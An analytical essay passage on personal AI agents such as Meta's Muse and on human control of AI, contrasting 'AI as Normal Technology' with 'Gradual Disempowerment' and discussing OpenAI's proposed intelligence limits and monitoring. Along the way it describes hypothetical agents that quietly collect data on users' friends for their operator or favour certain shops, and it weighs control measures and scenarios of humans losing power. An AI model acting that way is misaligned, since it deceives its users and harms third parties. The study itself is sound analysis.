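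This is one user's story, and a better-designed prompt might have prevented it. Mint's *OpenAI Dots vs Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Meta says Muse needs approval before it publishes, sends or spends. But an approval can cover one message or all future ones, and the seller misunderstood which he was giving. Engadget also found that, by default, Muse asked for permission before only some actions.

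By the last stage, the user gives the agent a goal without specifying everything that matters to her in reaching it. An agent selling her things might sell a watch that belonged to her grandfather, or describe a scratched lens as "in good condition". It can ask her first, but then she has to do some of the work she wanted to avoid.

The companies have purposes of their own. Meta can train its models on what people put into Muse unless they switch this off. According to Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026), Muse also builds a page about each person in the user's life, with their birthday and the history of the relationship. Those people never agreed to this, and some may never have used Muse. Meta says it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, and OpenAI lets users cap what a Dot can spend. Other companies can also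 limit what an agent does for its user, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

An agent could thus get its user a good price for the camera while collecting information about her friends for its operator. She can judge the price fairly easily but may never see what the agent collected.

### People with AI as the right comparison

Someone who sets only the goal can still be in charge, as a shipowner is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that this doesn't require a technical breakthrough. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also changed the world but took decades.

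Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but technology has made them far more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think we should compare AI with people who also have AI. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

They make an exception for tasks that depend on very fast calculation, such as chess, but expect few important tasks to be like this. As a test, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

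In principle, people using AI should never do worse than AI alone, because they can always accept its answer. This resembles Gwern's argument that an agent can always choose not to act, and it has a similar weakness. People have to know when to accept the answer, and the experiments collected by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people often misjudge when to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to keep control by approving every action. They think this either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe product without the delay. Instead, they recommend methods that engineers already use for other complex systems. On a self-steering ship, these might include:

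- an alarm that calls a person when the ship behaves unusually
- a rule that slows the ship if its sensors fail
- permission to steer but not to sell the cargo
- a delay before any decision that nobody could reverse

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They also expect companies to want this control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads on safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. They acknowledge that social media went differently, partly because harm from a feed of posts is much harder to trace than harm from a car crash.

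Personal agents resemble both. If a buyer turns up at the wrong door, the mistake is easy to trace to Muse, but nobody may notice an agent that slightly favours certain shops. The launch of Muse also seems to conflict with the claim that systems have to prove themselves before people rely on them. Infobae reports that serious faults came to light in the days before the launch, and that a researcher found a flaw that let attackers take over the agent. Meta fixed that flaw. Muse still topped App Store downloads and had 600,000 daily US users within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that selling cameras is the kind of fairly low-stakes work in which companies ought to discover such faults.

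*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. Another critical post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to take over most decisions that a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook makes. People moved to mental work when engines replaced muscle, and the post asks what they will move to when machines do mental work too.

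In a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis more modestly. They argued that AI has its effects when people use it, which gives institutions many chances to shape the outcome. They did not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because a system that improved its own design would still face external limits such as laws. They thought AI researchers were nowhere near building such a system, but added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. That falls well short of a system that improves itself without people, but it makes the footnote more important.

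### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also consider a gradual path, but fear that people would lose control along it. They argue that people influence institutions by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions depend on them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. They think this dependence may do more than those deliberate choices to make institutions serve people, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

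In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns money doing something others want. If machines did nearly all the work, companies would have less reason to pay people, and people would have less to spend on what they wanted.

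Suppose a shipping company uses agents to draft contracts and has a manager read each one. A rival lets its agents sign contracts and wins customers by answering in seconds. The first company then tells its manager to read one contract in twenty, and later only those that an agent marks as unusual. Nobody there wants to give up control, but each step keeps the company in business. Investors comparing the two companies would probably also push for less human review. Eventually, most of the contracts might be too complicated for people to understand without an agent's help.

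Governments would face similar pressure from rivals abroad. If most of their tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, they would have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Governments with automated police forces and armies would also no longer depend on officers who might refuse orders.

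One institution might not be able to correct another. A government could make up for people's weak position in the economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But people would then depend on the government while it depended less on them, which would leave them in a weak position in politics.

People as a whole could lose influence even if every agent did what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough. The early stages might also be pleasant, as Butler's first author feared when he predicted a slow bondage that people would hardly notice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, similar to Moravec's comfortable retirement, in which people stay rich but no longer steer the economy. In a worse outcome, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because machines use these resources more profitably.

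Formal approval could continue despite all of this. British monarchs still approve every Act of Parliament, but none has refused a bill since Queen Anne in 1708.

### Resistance and its timing

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. He borrows the image of technology as a door that people open and then decide whether to walk through. But he also thinks that expecting powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

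Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to get harder. Companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and governments could use AI to predict protests and stop them early. A dockworkers' strike works because the port needs them to unload ships. If the port has already automated unloading, the strike costs it nothing. Jedlička may be right that people will resist, but it matters whether they do so while institutions still need them.

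Institutions also serve some groups whose work they don't need. Many pensioners neither work nor serve in an army, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil, and it has remained one. These examples suggest that laws and habits can protect people who are not economically necessary. However, working people still collect Norway's taxes and staff its police, and most pensioners once worked or have relatives who do. Nobody has tested whether such protection would last if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

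In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi accepts the argument and says he knows of no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people have, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening human control over institutions, but don't claim to have a complete plan. Later in 2025 they presented the argument at a machine-learning conference under a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

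### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for limiting AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control. The second is to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of thresholds. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

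In 2017, Altman hoped that people and AI would merge into one team. The new proposal assumes that the abilities of people and of AI can grow at different speeds, so developers could hold one back while the other catches up. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes the accompanying statement that AI should "maximize human empowerment". At least in this proposal, OpenAI's leaders treat augmenting people and building more intelligent AI as separable.

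OpenAI would use several tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower figure. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested eight days earlier that developers should not pass an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI better. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check. Rival companies would also have to agree. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, at a "real competitive cost", which is a good argument for common rules.

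It isn't clear whether the comparison would be with people who use AI or people who don't. If human ability includes what people can do with AI, every better model also makes people more capable, and the limit could keep rising by itself. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI might hardly exceed people. Comparing AI with people who don't use it would make the limit much stricter, but would leave out the augmentation that OpenAI wants to encourage.

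Perplexity also doesn't measure how independently a system acts. Two agents running on the same model could have the same perplexity even if only one had permission to spend money. For Kulveit and colleagues, a limit on intelligence would miss much of the danger, because cheap agents of roughly human ability could replace most workers. The proposal is better suited to systems that people can no longer understand. Its first threshold concerns whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend monitoring as a form of control.

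### Evidence that could separate the views

We can't yet tell from jobs and wages whether people are losing influence. Derek Thompson observed in 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, that economic growth in the United States was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and radiologists' employment and pay were still rising. These observations fit the idea that AI is a normal technology. But they also fit a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do everything.

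Other observations would distinguish them better.

| What to observe | In favour of Narayanan and Kapoor | In favour of Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | People refuse harmful requests hidden among routine ones | People approve almost everything |
| Spending by agents | It stays within limits that people review and change | A growing share of spending has no human supervision |
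| Companies after a serious failure | They restrict their agents and stay competitive | They restore the agents' authority to keep up with rivals |
| Governments that live on AI profits | They keep funding schools and respecting elections | They cut services and rights once they need fewer workers |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting the major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A rise in either figure would show where to check whether people can still take back the decisions they have delegated. It wouldn't prove that they had lost control, since an owner can delegate a decision without giving up the power to reclaim it.

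A company could check whether it is still in charge of its agents by ordering them to do something that would lose money, such as turning away a profitable customer, and seeing whether they complied. It should then see whether its managers would let the order stand for a year while a rival served that customer. Switching the agents off for a day would be a poorer test, because most companies would also stop if they lost electricity, and that doesn't mean electricity is in charge.
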